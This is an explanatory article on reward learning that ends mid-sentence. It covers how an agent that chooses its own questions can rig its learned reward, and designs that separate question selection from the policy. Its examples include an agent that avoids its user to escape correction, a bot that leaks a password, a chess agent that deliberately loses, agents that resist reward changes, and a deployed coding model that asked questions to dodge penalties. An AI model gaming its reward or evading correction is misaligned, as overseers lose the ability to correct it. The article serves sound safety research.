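# Separating question selection from reward optimization in reward learning

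## How choosing the questions lets an agent choose its own reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The scores come from a reward function, and the policy is the part of the system that chooses actions to get a high score. Good reward functions are hard to write. Designers tend to start with a simple one, see the agent score well by doing something they didn't intend, patch the function, and repeat the process. Reward learning is an attempt to avoid this cycle by having the system ask people questions and infer from their answers what it should reward.

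An agent that learns its reward by asking people questions, while also maximizing that reward, can gain by influencing the answers. If one answer would give it an easy goal and another a hard one, it gets more reward by asking whoever will give the easy answer, or by wording the question to elicit it. Separating question selection from reward optimization means taking the choice of questions away from the policy, which is the part of the system that gains from particular answers.

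### Learning first, or learning while acting

The best-known form of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to tune large language models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the usual loop. A policy produces candidate outputs. A person looks at two of them and picks the better one; each such request for a judgment is a query. The choices train a reward model, a learned estimate of what people want, and further training then pushes the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. The link between scores and choices is a formula for the probability that a person prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$, given the input $x$:

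$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger gap moves it closer to 0 or 1. To choose which pairs people see, the original version of the system kept several reward models and picked the comparisons on which they disagreed most.

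When the answers arrive matters as much as how the system uses them. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a data set of preferences already collected, from online RLHF, which keeps collecting them during training. All the answers in offline RLHF are collected before policy optimization begins, whereas in online RLHF the policy's current behavior can affect later answers that will help determine its score.

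Developers still have reasons to accept the online version. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one of the two main challenges with preference data is that developers need to collect it on outputs of the model being trained. A more basic reason, given in an article on the explanatory site Arbital, is that people would like an AI system to ask when it is unsure, and a system that asks during a task is mixing learning with acting.

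### The child who asks about a career

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simple example in which a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. The parent's answer permanently becomes the child's goal. The child takes one action, M (ask the mother) or F (ask the father), and hears one answer, B (banker) or D (doctor), so there are four possible histories: MB, MD, FB and FD. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the banker reward function $R_B$ gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function $R_D$ gives a reward of 1, whichever parent the child asks.

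There are also four possible worlds, BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the answer the mother would give if asked and the second is the father's. If the child already knows that the world is BD, then the child knows the mother will say banker and the father doctor. Asking the mother leads to $R_B$ and a payoff of 10, while asking the father leads to $R_D$ and a payoff of 1. A child who wants the highest payoff therefore asks the mother.

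Formally, this child has learned what its reward is. But it already knew both answers, so asking a parent taught it nothing and only let it pick its own reward function.

Why bother with the question, if the child knows the answer? Because the rule counts only answers actually received. Knowing what the mother would say does not make banking the goal; hearing her say it does. (Agents in a small gridworld version of the example duly walked over to "check".)

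An agent can choose an answer by how it phrases the question as well as by whom it asks. Rohin Shah, discussing the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, gives the example of a student, Sandra, who needs to know when a project is due. She expects that if she simply asks her teacher, the reply will be "later this week". So she asks whether it is due next week or the week after, and she gets a better deadline when the teacher says next week.

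### Riggable, unriggable, uninfluenceable

To state the problem with the child's procedure precisely, Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process $\rho$ as a rule that takes a complete history $h_n$ of the agent's $n$ actions and observations and returns a probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ for each candidate reward function $R$. The agent has a policy $\pi$ and a prior $\xi$ over which environment $\mu$ it is in. The career rule puts probability 1 on $R_B$ after any answer of "banker" and on $R_D$ after any answer of "doctor".

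After a complete history, the rule's expected reward function is the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$$

The process is unriggable if, starting from any partial history $h_m$, the quantity

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

comes out the same for every policy $\pi$. In words: the agent may find out more or less about its goal depending on what it does, but it can't push the expected result in any direction. Otherwise the process is riggable. A post accompanying the paper, *Learning and manipulating learning*, connects this to a familiar rule of probability, conservation of expected evidence: if you can predict which way your beliefs will move, they should have moved already. The post's example is an agent whose goal depends on which way up a tossed coin is lying. Looking at the coin leaves the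 agent certain of its goal, not looking leaves it at fifty-fifty, and the average is the same. Turning the coin over to heads breaks the rule.

Uninfluenceable is a stronger property, and of a different kind. It requires that there be some fact of the matter for the agent to discover. Formally, there has to be a distribution $\eta$ that assigns reward functions to environments, with no mention of the agent's actions, such that the learning process amounts to working out which environment one is in:

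$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's future beliefs about the environment, averaged over everything it might observe, equal its current beliefs. The expected reward function therefore does not depend on the agent's policy.

None of these labels belongs to the career rule as such. The rule stays fixed while the prior changes, and the same rule falls under each heading in turn:

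| What the child believes about the parents | Expected reward function if it asks the mother | Expected reward function if it asks the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, 1/2 each | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | uninfluenceable |
| All four worlds, 1/4 each | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | unriggable but influenceable |
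| BD for certain | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | riggable |

If the parents are sure to agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the world, and asking either of them reveals it. If the world is certain to be BD, where one parent would answer B and the other D, the child determines the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

For the middle row, suppose some $\eta$ did fix the right career in each world. When the mother says banker, the worlds BB and BD remain, equally likely, and the rule assigns probability 1 to $R_B$. That probability must be the average of the probabilities $\eta$ gives $R_B$ in the two worlds, so both must be 1, and $\eta$ must make banker correct in BD. But when the father says doctor, DD and BD remain and the rule assigns probability 1 to $R_D$, so by the same argument $\eta$ must make doctor correct in BD. Banker and doctor can't both be correct in BD, so no such $\eta$ exists,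 and when the parents disagree the answer depends on which parent the child asks.

In general, the chance of ending up a banker is $P(BB) + P(BD)$ through the mother and $P(BB) + P(DB)$ through the father. These are equal exactly when the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested, as a guess, that being uninfluenceable is like a treatment having zero effect on each individual, while being unriggable is like it having zero effect on average. The middle row fits this intuition, because switching from mother to father changes the child's career in opposite ways in BD and DB, and the two changes cancel.

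### What an unriggable process still permits

Canceling on average is a weak guarantee. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. On heads, it plays white and its reward function gives a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets the complementary reward function, which gives 1 if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function has probability 1/2 whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable.

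The agent swaps because it then plays white with a reward for white's failure, or black with a reward for white's victory, and losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. An agent that would win about half its games against this opponent gets an average reward of about 1/2 if it doesn't swap and close to 1 if it does.

The formula for what the agent maximizes shows where the gap is. The value of a policy is

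$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

so each history gets its score from the reward function which that same history selected. Unriggability fixes the average reward function. It doesn't fix which reward function goes with which situation, and that pairing is what the chess agent rearranges. Shah's student can do the same with homework: without changing how many early and late deadlines she gets overall, Sandra steers the teacher into early deadlines for the easy projects and late ones for the hard projects.

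Another, easier manipulation is to pick the reward function at random. An earlier post on the subject, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, describes an agent that can either do this or wait for a human to confirm its reward function. If both options have fifty-fifty outcomes, a rule that counts either as "learning" is unriggable, even though the agent learns nothing about the human by picking at random.

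Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, from unriggable to uninfluenceable. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that predicts the same observations after every history and action, and yields the same expected reward function after every complete history. This second process has its own prior and may be defined on a different set of environments, which can always be the set of all deterministic ones. For the middle row of the table, the new process assigns the reward $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ to the world BB, $\tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$ to DD, and an even mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$ to BD and DB. These are odd goals, but they average out correctly. After the mother says banker, BB and BD are equally likely, and the mean of their two rewards is $R_B$.

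The two processes have the same expectations, so they have the same values and the same optimal behavior. The chess process also has an uninfluenceable counterpart, and the best policy under that counterpart is still to swap the rewards and lose. The theorem therefore relates the two definitions but doesn't make an unriggable process any safer to run.

Armstrong's follow-up post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, retells the result with a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child decides to ask. The child sees answers with the same probabilities as in the middle row, but now a single fact, the ghost's opinion, determines both parents' replies. The ghost makes a difference once the child can learn more. If the child finds the ghost's diary, its forecasts for both parents shift together and the process stays unriggable. If instead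 there is no ghost and the child finds the mother's diary, which shows that she will say banker, then BB and BD remain at 1/2 each. Asking her now gives a reward of 10 for certain, while asking the father gives 5.5 on average, so the child again gains by choosing which parent to ask. (Strictly, a process that allows such a discovery was never unriggable, because the definition covers every partial history.) An unriggable process with no underlying fact therefore depends on a coincidence of probabilities, which ordinary true information tends to destroy.

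Both definitions also leave a good deal out, and an "uninfluenceable" process does not make the human safe from influence. A comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines a process that always returns the same reward function, which measures how much the human teacher smiles. The agent's actions can't change which reward function is returned, so the process is unriggable and, by the definition above, uninfluenceable. The agent still has a reason to drug the teacher. The commenter takes this as a sign that the mathematical approach is probably a dead end. That seems too strong, because the definitions address whether the agent can choose its goal, and a bad goal that nobody can change is a separate problem.

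### Accepting less under every candidate reward

Riggable processes have a stranger defect, which a slight change to the career example shows. The world is still BD for certain, but asking the mother now carries a 1-point penalty, whichever career the child ends up with.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the banker reward | 9 | 10 |
| Score under the doctor reward | 0 | 1 |

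Asking the father scores one point higher in both rows, so a child sure of which career it wanted, whether banker or doctor, would ask him. But the child in the example gets the banker reward only by asking the mother and the doctor reward only by asking the father. It therefore compares the 9 at top left with the 1 at bottom right, and asks the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this relative to another if, from some history on, every outcome it can lead to scores lower than every outcome of the other, under every reward function the process could return. They prove that an optimal policy never does this when the process is unriggable. To prove it, they pick a threshold for each reward function, below everything the better policy could earn and above everything the worse one could. The better policy then earns more than the average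 threshold, and the worse policy earns less. Since the process is unriggable, the average threshold is the same for both policies, so the worse one cannot be optimal.

A process is riggable exactly when some relabeling of its reward functions makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabeling keeps the process's rule the same and changes how much reward the candidate functions give, in a way that preserves weighted averages. Some riggable processes therefore don't lead to this sacrifice until their rewards are relabeled. The original career example is one of them, because asking either parent is equally good under each fixed career. Subtracting a point for asking the mother is a permitted relabeling, and it makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

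An earlier post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, makes the same point about dominated choices, and one of its readers gave a more concrete example. An agent can give a person heroin or first ask whether to. If it gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and concludes that giving is worth 5 and asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, the person says no, and it concludes that giving is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better under either conclusion, but the agent gives the heroin because that earns it a reward of 5, while asking would earn it 1.

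The same reader suggested having the agent act on its current estimate of the reward and update that estimate only after seeing the result. This removes the agent's motive to choose questions that lead to a more convenient goal, but it creates a motive to avoid answers altogether, as the delivery robot in the Arbital article shows. The robot thinks it 60% likely that its user wants a parcel delivered to their home and 40% likely that the user wants it at the office, so it acts on "home". One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user saw the robot, they could easily redirect it to the office. But delivering to the office is worth nothing under the reward the robot is maximizing now, so it will take a longer route to avoid being seen.

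It is harder to say how much this happens in practice. In 2020, Shah thought most reward learning setups of the time would be vulnerable to it, given a powerful enough optimizer. Shah attributed the problem to training the part that acts while keeping the update rule fixed, so that the acting part learns to exploit the update rule. In an exchange with Armstrong quoted in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Shah argued that an agent reasoning correctly about a fixed but unknown reward would have nothing to rig.

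The closest observed case comes from a commercial product. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a coding model that the company Cursor retrains every few hours on its users' reactions. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made to code. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers changed the reward function after they noticed the rate of editing starting to fall steeply. This isn't rigging in the sense defined above, because the reward rule was fixed rather than learned from the answers, but it does show a trained policy asking questions because of their effect on its score.

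Another post, *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, shows how small a change can make a process riggable. A bot guards the private part of an internet forum and earns reward for admitting users who know the password. At first it only checks what people type. Its designers then let it approach users with one set message asking for the password. The process is still uninfluenceable, because the bot can't affect whether a user knows the password. But once the designers let it write any message, the bot can earn the most reward by telling every user the password and letting them all in.

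## What separation requires and what it then guarantees

The forum bot's trouble began when it could write its own questions. Separation is a general design that gives that job to something else, and it has three roles. A selector chooses which query people get next. A learner turns the queries and answers into a reward function. The policy acts to score well under that function and has no control over which queries the selector chooses.

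Separation depends on which parts can affect which others, so it helps to draw these influences. The three parts don't have to be separate programs, and the policy may see every question and answer.

### Drawing the arrows

The usual drawing is a causal influence diagram, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines as a set of variables joined by arrows that form no loops. Decision nodes represent the agent's decisions, utility nodes represent its utility (here, its score), and ordinary nodes represent everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Any other arrow means that one variable directly affects another. The decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

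If no chain of arrows leads from the decision to a variable, that variable has the same probability distribution under every policy. Everitt, Carey and colleagues also define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has when it can raise its score by influencing a variable. They prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. In their example, a system recommends posts and is scored on clicks. Posts affect users' opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain by changing users' opinions.

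The concern in reward learning is that the policy can affect its score by influencing the queries and answers that determine the learned reward function. Armstrong and colleagues model the general case this way, with the reward function depending on the whole history and therefore on the policy. They would prefer that it depend only on the environment. Armstrong later split the agent's observations into data, which determine the reward function, and states, which the reward function scores. Separation relies on this split. The policy is meant to influence the states and may do so freely, but it must have no effect on the data.

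| Part of the system | What can affect it |
|---|---|
| Next query | Earlier queries and answers, outside randomness |
| Answer | The query, facts the policy can't affect |
| Learned reward function | The queries and answers |
| Policy's actions | Anything, including the queries, the answers and the learned reward function |
| Score | The learned reward function, the states the policy brings about |

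Each arrow missing from a diagram is a claim that one thing has no effect on another, and the diagram is reliable only if the designer knows that these claims are true. An arrow that is present means only that there may be an effect. As Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a diagram can therefore rule out a motive but can't show that an agent has it. It also doesn't measure how strong a motive is.

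### Four conditions and a proof

The policy has no influence on the learned reward function if four conditions hold:

1. Each query depends only on earlier queries and answers and on randomness from outside the policy.
2. Each answer depends only on the query and on facts the policy can't affect.
3. The rule that turns queries and answers into a reward function stays fixed.
4. The policy doesn't decide when the questioning ends.

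This follows from Armstrong and colleagues' definitions, although they don't set it out in this form. Let $u_k$ be the outside randomness available to the selector in round $k$, and let $\theta$ stand for all the facts that bear on people's answers, including their lapses of attention. Query $q_k$ and answer $d_k$ are then

$$q_k = f_k(q_1, d_1, \dots, q_{k-1}, d_{k-1}, u_k), \qquad d_k = g_k(q_k, \theta)$$

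where "stop asking" counts as one of the possible values of $q_k$. When the questioning stops, the learner applies a fixed function $L$ to the whole record and returns the reward function $R$.

If $\theta$ and all the $u_k$ are held constant, any two policies produce the same record, by induction on the rounds. In round one there are no earlier answers, so the query is $f_1(u_1)$ under both policies, and its answer is the same too. If the records agree up to round $k-1$, then $f_k$ has the same inputs under both policies and gives the same query or the same decision to stop. If there is a query, $g_k$ gives the same answer, so the records also agree in round $k$. Since $L$ is the same function applied to the same record, it returns the same $R$. The policy can't change the distribution of $\theta$ and the $u_k$, so the distribution of $R$ is also the same under every policy.

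In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this makes the process uninfluenceable. If we treat $\theta$ and the $u_k$ as part of the environment, each environment has exactly one reward function, which the agent learns by reading the record. An uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, so an optimal policy never sacrifices reward with certainty.

The proof also holds in each individual case, not just on average. A separated system therefore doesn't rely on a balance of probabilities that a discovery like the mother's diary could upset. The child can learn more about which reward function is coming by reading diaries, but can't change it.

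Dropping any one condition lets the policy influence which reward is learned. The earlier examples cover three of the conditions. The child chose which parent to ask, the forum bot told users the answer, and the chess agent swapped the rule that connected the coin to its reward. For the condition on stopping, suppose that a fair coin picks a parent in each round, the latest answer counts, and the child may stop at any time within three rounds. The mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants "banker" stops the first time it hears that answer, which happens with probability $1 - (1/2)^3 = 7/8$. If the number of rounds were fixed, the probability of ending with "banker" would be $1/2$, so the child can influence the result without choosing any of the questions.

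The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary to avoid this weakness. A learner that reasons correctly about a fixed but unknown reward also avoids it, because its expected conclusion is the same however long the questioning lasts. The conditions are useful because the proof works for any function $L$ and does not require the learner to have an accurate model of how people answer.

A recent theorem about training language models has the same structure. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two runs of a training procedure that use all the same random draws but different programs for checking answers. If the checker supplies neither training inputs nor decisions, the runs follow the same path. Developers may still record which answers were correct, as long as doing so doesn't affect later training or its random state.

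Separation also requires that the randomness come from outside. This fails if the policy and the selector take random numbers from the same generator, because a policy that uses one extra number then changes the selector's next query.

### A coin picks the parent

For the career example, the simplest separated design is to let a fair coin decide which parent answers, once, before the child can do anything about it. If the world is certain to be BD, the child becomes a banker with probability 1/2. More generally, the probability is

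$$P(BB) + \tfrac12 P(BD) + \tfrac12 P(DB)$$

and nothing the child does appears in the formula. In the BD world, this costs the child almost half its expected score, which falls from 10 to 5.5. It can't do anything to get the difference back.

A selector can meet all four conditions and still put the child in the wrong career. If the mother's opinion is the one that should count, the coin leads to the wrong career half the time in BD. "Always ask the father" and "always ask the mother" also meet all four conditions. In BD, the first always makes the child a doctor and the second always makes it a banker. The three selectors produce different results, and the child can't influence any of them. Taking the choice of questions away from the policy gives it to whoever designs the selector, and a careless designer can do as much damage as a child who manipulates the choice.

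An earlier version of the paper by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues has a gridworld with worse advisers. An expert knows whether rocks or diamonds are valuable, while a fool approves of both. Choosing between them with a coin flip is neutral, but the agent gets the fool's opinion half the time.

The extreme case is a learner that asks no questions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward function uninformed if it carries no information about the environment or the true reward. One example is a reward model that has received no human feedback and still has its random initial settings. An agent can still optimize such a function, but its goal will be essentially arbitrary. Since there are no questions or answers to influence, the process satisfies all four conditions.

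### Learning everything before acting

Offline learning finishes collecting answers before the policy starts to train. If the learner is also fixed, this timing is enough to satisfy the conditions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest a similar fix for their recommender. Its score would come from the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of from real clicks, so changing the user's opinions would not raise the score. The model has to predict what the original user would have clicked on, without including the effect of earlier posts, so they suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if offered individually.

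Separation allows the policy to act while the selector is still asking questions. But the proof shows that the selector could ask all its questions first and arrive at the same reward function, provided the same facts were available, because the policy's actions don't change the record. The benefit of overlapping is mostly in timing. The policy can start work before the questioning is over, and people's answers can take account of new events that the policy didn't cause.

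They also share a weakness. A strictly separated selector can't ask about the policy's current behavior, because the query would then depend on the policy. But as the policy changes, it can move to behavior for which the learned reward function is unreliable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this shift as a key trigger of reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what people wanted.

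A policy can exploit an evaluator that it can't change. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training in which an AI judge replaces human raters. The judge is weaker than the policy, and its weights stay frozen. The experimenters count it as reward hacking when the judge's verdicts agree less with the correct answers as training goes on. Because the judge doesn't change, the decline comes from changes in the answers it assesses.

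### One network with separate objectives

The selector, learner and policy are not separate if they share a single network, even if each has its own training objective. Sharing a network would take less compute, and the selector would get no credit for helping the policy score well. But training the policy would also change the weights that the selector and learner use. In the diagram, this is an arrow from the policy to the next query and another from the policy to the learning rule.

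*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) presents an argument for sharing a network between roles. It describes a planning system with an Actor, a Judge and an Editor, and compares how much the Actor could gain, with and without sharing, from a small change that raises its own objective without making its plans more correct. An Actor with its own network can change in any direction. With a shared network, the comparison allows only changes that leave the Judge and the Editor unaffected, which limits the Actor's changes to a small part of the network.

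The result assumes that training the Judge and the Editor holds the shared part in place. If it doesn't, sharing gives the Actor a way to change the Judge. The analysis also covers only small steps from a starting point, so it only weakly supports sharing a network over a long training run.

The combination looks riskier when one model both generates answers and judges them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that generation and judging can converge on the same shortcuts, and says that preventing this strictly requires outside human preference data. This differs from sharing a model among the players, as in the debate experiment, where one model plays both debaters and learns from both roles but shares no weights with the judge.

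### Agents that ignore future updates

Another approach leaves the policy able to influence its reward function and removes the benefit of doing so. An ordinary agent choosing an action at time $k$ adds up its future rewards using whatever reward function will be in force at each later time $t$. The alternative is to score the whole future with the present one:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

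Here $S_t$ is the state and $\Theta_t$ is the settings of the reward function at time $t$, and $m$ is the last time step. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

The formula alone isn't enough. The delivery robot already judged every route by its present goal, but it still took a detour to avoid the user because it foresaw that its later self would obey a correction. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues remove the detour by having the agent plan as if its reward function will never change. They first called such agents "time-inconsistency-unaware" and later "TI-ignoring". A TI-ignoring robot plans without considering that a correction could change its behavior, so it has no reason to avoid passing the restaurant. It still obeys the correction if the user gives one.

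In their gridworld, the designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially favors rocks. The agent can have the reward function corrected by visiting the user, or switch the rewards itself on certain other squares. The optimal ordinary agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both. If an agent uses its present reward function but foresees the correction, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

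This result depends on the reward function having no direct effect on the world. If other people or machines can inspect the reward function, for example, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values each action as if the best available action will follow, may naturally be TI-ignoring. Agents trained with some variants of SARSA, which uses the action the agent takes next, may instead anticipate changes to their reward function and resist them.

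*MONA* (2025) applies a similar remedy more widely. Its agent learns from the immediate reward and approval for each action, without credit for what comes later. By the causal influence diagram test, it has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent may have an incentive to control all of them. An agent trained this way wouldn't ask a question to get an easier goal later.

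An agent with no incentive to influence something can still influence it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, simulated a recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Removing its incentive to shift their preferences slowed the drift but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some. Their method is safe only if the thing to be protected is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Suppose a TI-ignoring child passes the father on its way somewhere else, and he says it should be a doctor. The child becomes a doctor because of the route it took, even though it had no wish to become one. Under the four conditions, its route would make no difference.

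TI-ignoring agents also assign no value to learning more about their goal, so they have no reason to seek answers or to protect the channel through which people correct them. Nor do they prepare for their goal to change. One might spend hours moving rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, hours taking them out again. They also have no particular reason to avoid steps that can't be undone. In a separated system, by contrast, the policy can plan for several possible reward functions while the answers are still coming in.

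TI-ignoring agents, however, tolerate changes that separation forbids. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Separation therefore requires a fixed learning rule, so designers who find a fault in the learner by watching the policy can't correct it without giving the policy some influence. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. The agent would plan for the answers that an uninfluenceable process might still produce, while ignoring the possibility that people will change the process. If the learning went wrong, people could replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no motive to stop them.

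## A fixed rule that picks the most informative question

A coin flip between the parents satisfies the four conditions, but it can ask questions whose answers give the learner no new information. A selector can do better with an acquisition function, a formula that scores each candidate question, usually by how much information its answer is expected to give. The selector then asks the question with the highest score. The formula stays the same, but the selector's choices change as answers come in.

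### Measuring a question in bits

The standard score is expected information gain. The selector starts with a set of possible reward functions and a probability for each. It also needs an answer model, which is an assumption about how likely a person is to give each answer if a given reward function is correct. For every candidate question, the selector calculates how uncertain it would be about the reward function after each possible answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts that average from its current uncertainty. It asks the question with the largest expected drop, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, and repeats.

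Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the gain from a question $Q$ with answer $q$, when the unknown reward parameters are $\omega$, in two equivalent ways:

$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(\omega) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(\omega \mid q, Q)\big] = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big]$$

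In the second version, the first term is the selector's uncertainty about the answer, and the second term is how unsure the person would be when answering. A good question is one whose answer the selector can't predict but the person can give easily.

Suppose "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely to be the right career, and the selector can ask one of three people. One always names the right career, another names it 90% of the time, and the third tosses a coin. All three are as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", so the first term is 1 bit for each. The second term is 0, 0.47 and 1 bit respectively, so the gains are 1, 0.53 and 0 bits. A question with two possible answers can yield at most 1 bit. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) gives this limit as the reason learning from comparisons can take thousands of questions.

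An older score, volume removal, measures how much probability the answer is expected to eliminate:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\,\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[1 - P(q \mid Q, \omega)\big]$$

With two possible answers, this equals $1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the overall probability of the first answer. Its maximum is 1/2, at $p = 1/2$, so the coin-tosser scores as well as the person who is always right. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing someone the same clip twice also gets the maximum score. A less extreme case is a robot that knows only that its user's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 meters per second, and asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. Bıyık and colleagues think volume removal had worked in practice because the optimizers tended to miss the highest-scoring questions and return more useful ones.

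The third score is disagreement within an ensemble (a group) of reward models. The original RLHF system used this score, measured as the variance of the models' predictions (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). If a fraction $p$ of the models prefer the first clip, the variance of their votes is $p(1-p)$ (*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2023). Another option is the variance of the models' predicted probabilities, which the table shows for an ensemble of two models, one for each career.

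| Person asked | Information gain | Volume removal | Ensemble variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0 |

Disagreement works well here because both models predict that the third person tosses a coin. Real ensembles also disagree because each model makes its own errors. *S-EPOA* (2024) shows that if these errors are independent and of a fixed size, disagreement rises as two clips get closer in true reward, so the rule favors pairs that people find hard to tell apart. Disagreement also only loosely indicates where the ensemble is wrong. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) measured disagreement among five models on 37,614 pairs of responses. The average variance was 0.0100 where the ensemble's preference differed from a synthetic judge's and 0.0057 where the two matched.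 Christiano and colleagues called their method a crude approximation and found that it made results worse on some tasks.

Ensembles remain popular because computing information gain requires many samples from a distribution over reward models, and drawing them takes a lot of computation for a large neural network. Zhou and Biyik reduce this computation by tracking uncertainty in only a small subspace of the network's parameters.

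### Why the size of the payoff makes no difference

None of these scores includes the reward the policy could earn. Suppose the right career is again equally likely to be banker or doctor. The father names it correctly 90% of the time, while the mother always says "banker". The child loses 5 points for asking her, and it adopts whichever answer it hears as its goal.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
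|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Child's expected score if banking pays 10 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Child's expected score if banking pays 1,000 | 995 | 500.5 |

A child that chooses questions for their effect on its score asks the father when the reward for banking is 10 and the mother when it is 1,000. A selector that uses information gain asks the father in both cases.

Reward sizes can still affect the information gain through the answer model. Under the logistic formula, people choose more reliably when the gap between two rewards is larger, so multiplying a candidate reward function by 100 can change the information gain. Adding a constant has no effect because the formula uses only differences. In the career example, banking has the same payoff in every history, so raising that payoff from 10 to 1,000 only adds a constant 990. In either case, the score contains no bonus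 for hearing one answer instead of the other.

Information gain ignores payoffs, so it can waste questions on parameters that make no difference to behavior, as Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. They describe an alternative from Wilde and colleagues, which looks for two plausible reward functions where mistaking one for the other would lead to much worse behavior, then asks the person to compare the best behavior under each. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues' own rule lets the designer specify what makes two reward functions similar, such as ranking behaviors in the same order.

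Wilde and colleagues' rule uses reward sizes, but it can still be part of a separated system. The four conditions limit what the policy can influence, and they allow question selection to depend on how serious a mistake would be. A question selected this way is worth asking whatever the answer is.

### Choosing questions for high possible reward

Online training of language models often uses a different approach, optimistic exploration, which has people judge responses that might be very good. In ordinary online training, people compare pairs of responses from the model's usual output, so a good response that the model rarely produces may never come up. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen even with only two possible responses. Training can miss the better one for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the penalty for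 moving away from the starting model gets weaker.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, state a simple version of the remedy. For a prompt $x$ and possible responses $y$, choose the reward model $r$ that maximizes

$$\alpha \max_y r(x,y) - \mathcal{L}(r; \mathcal{D})$$

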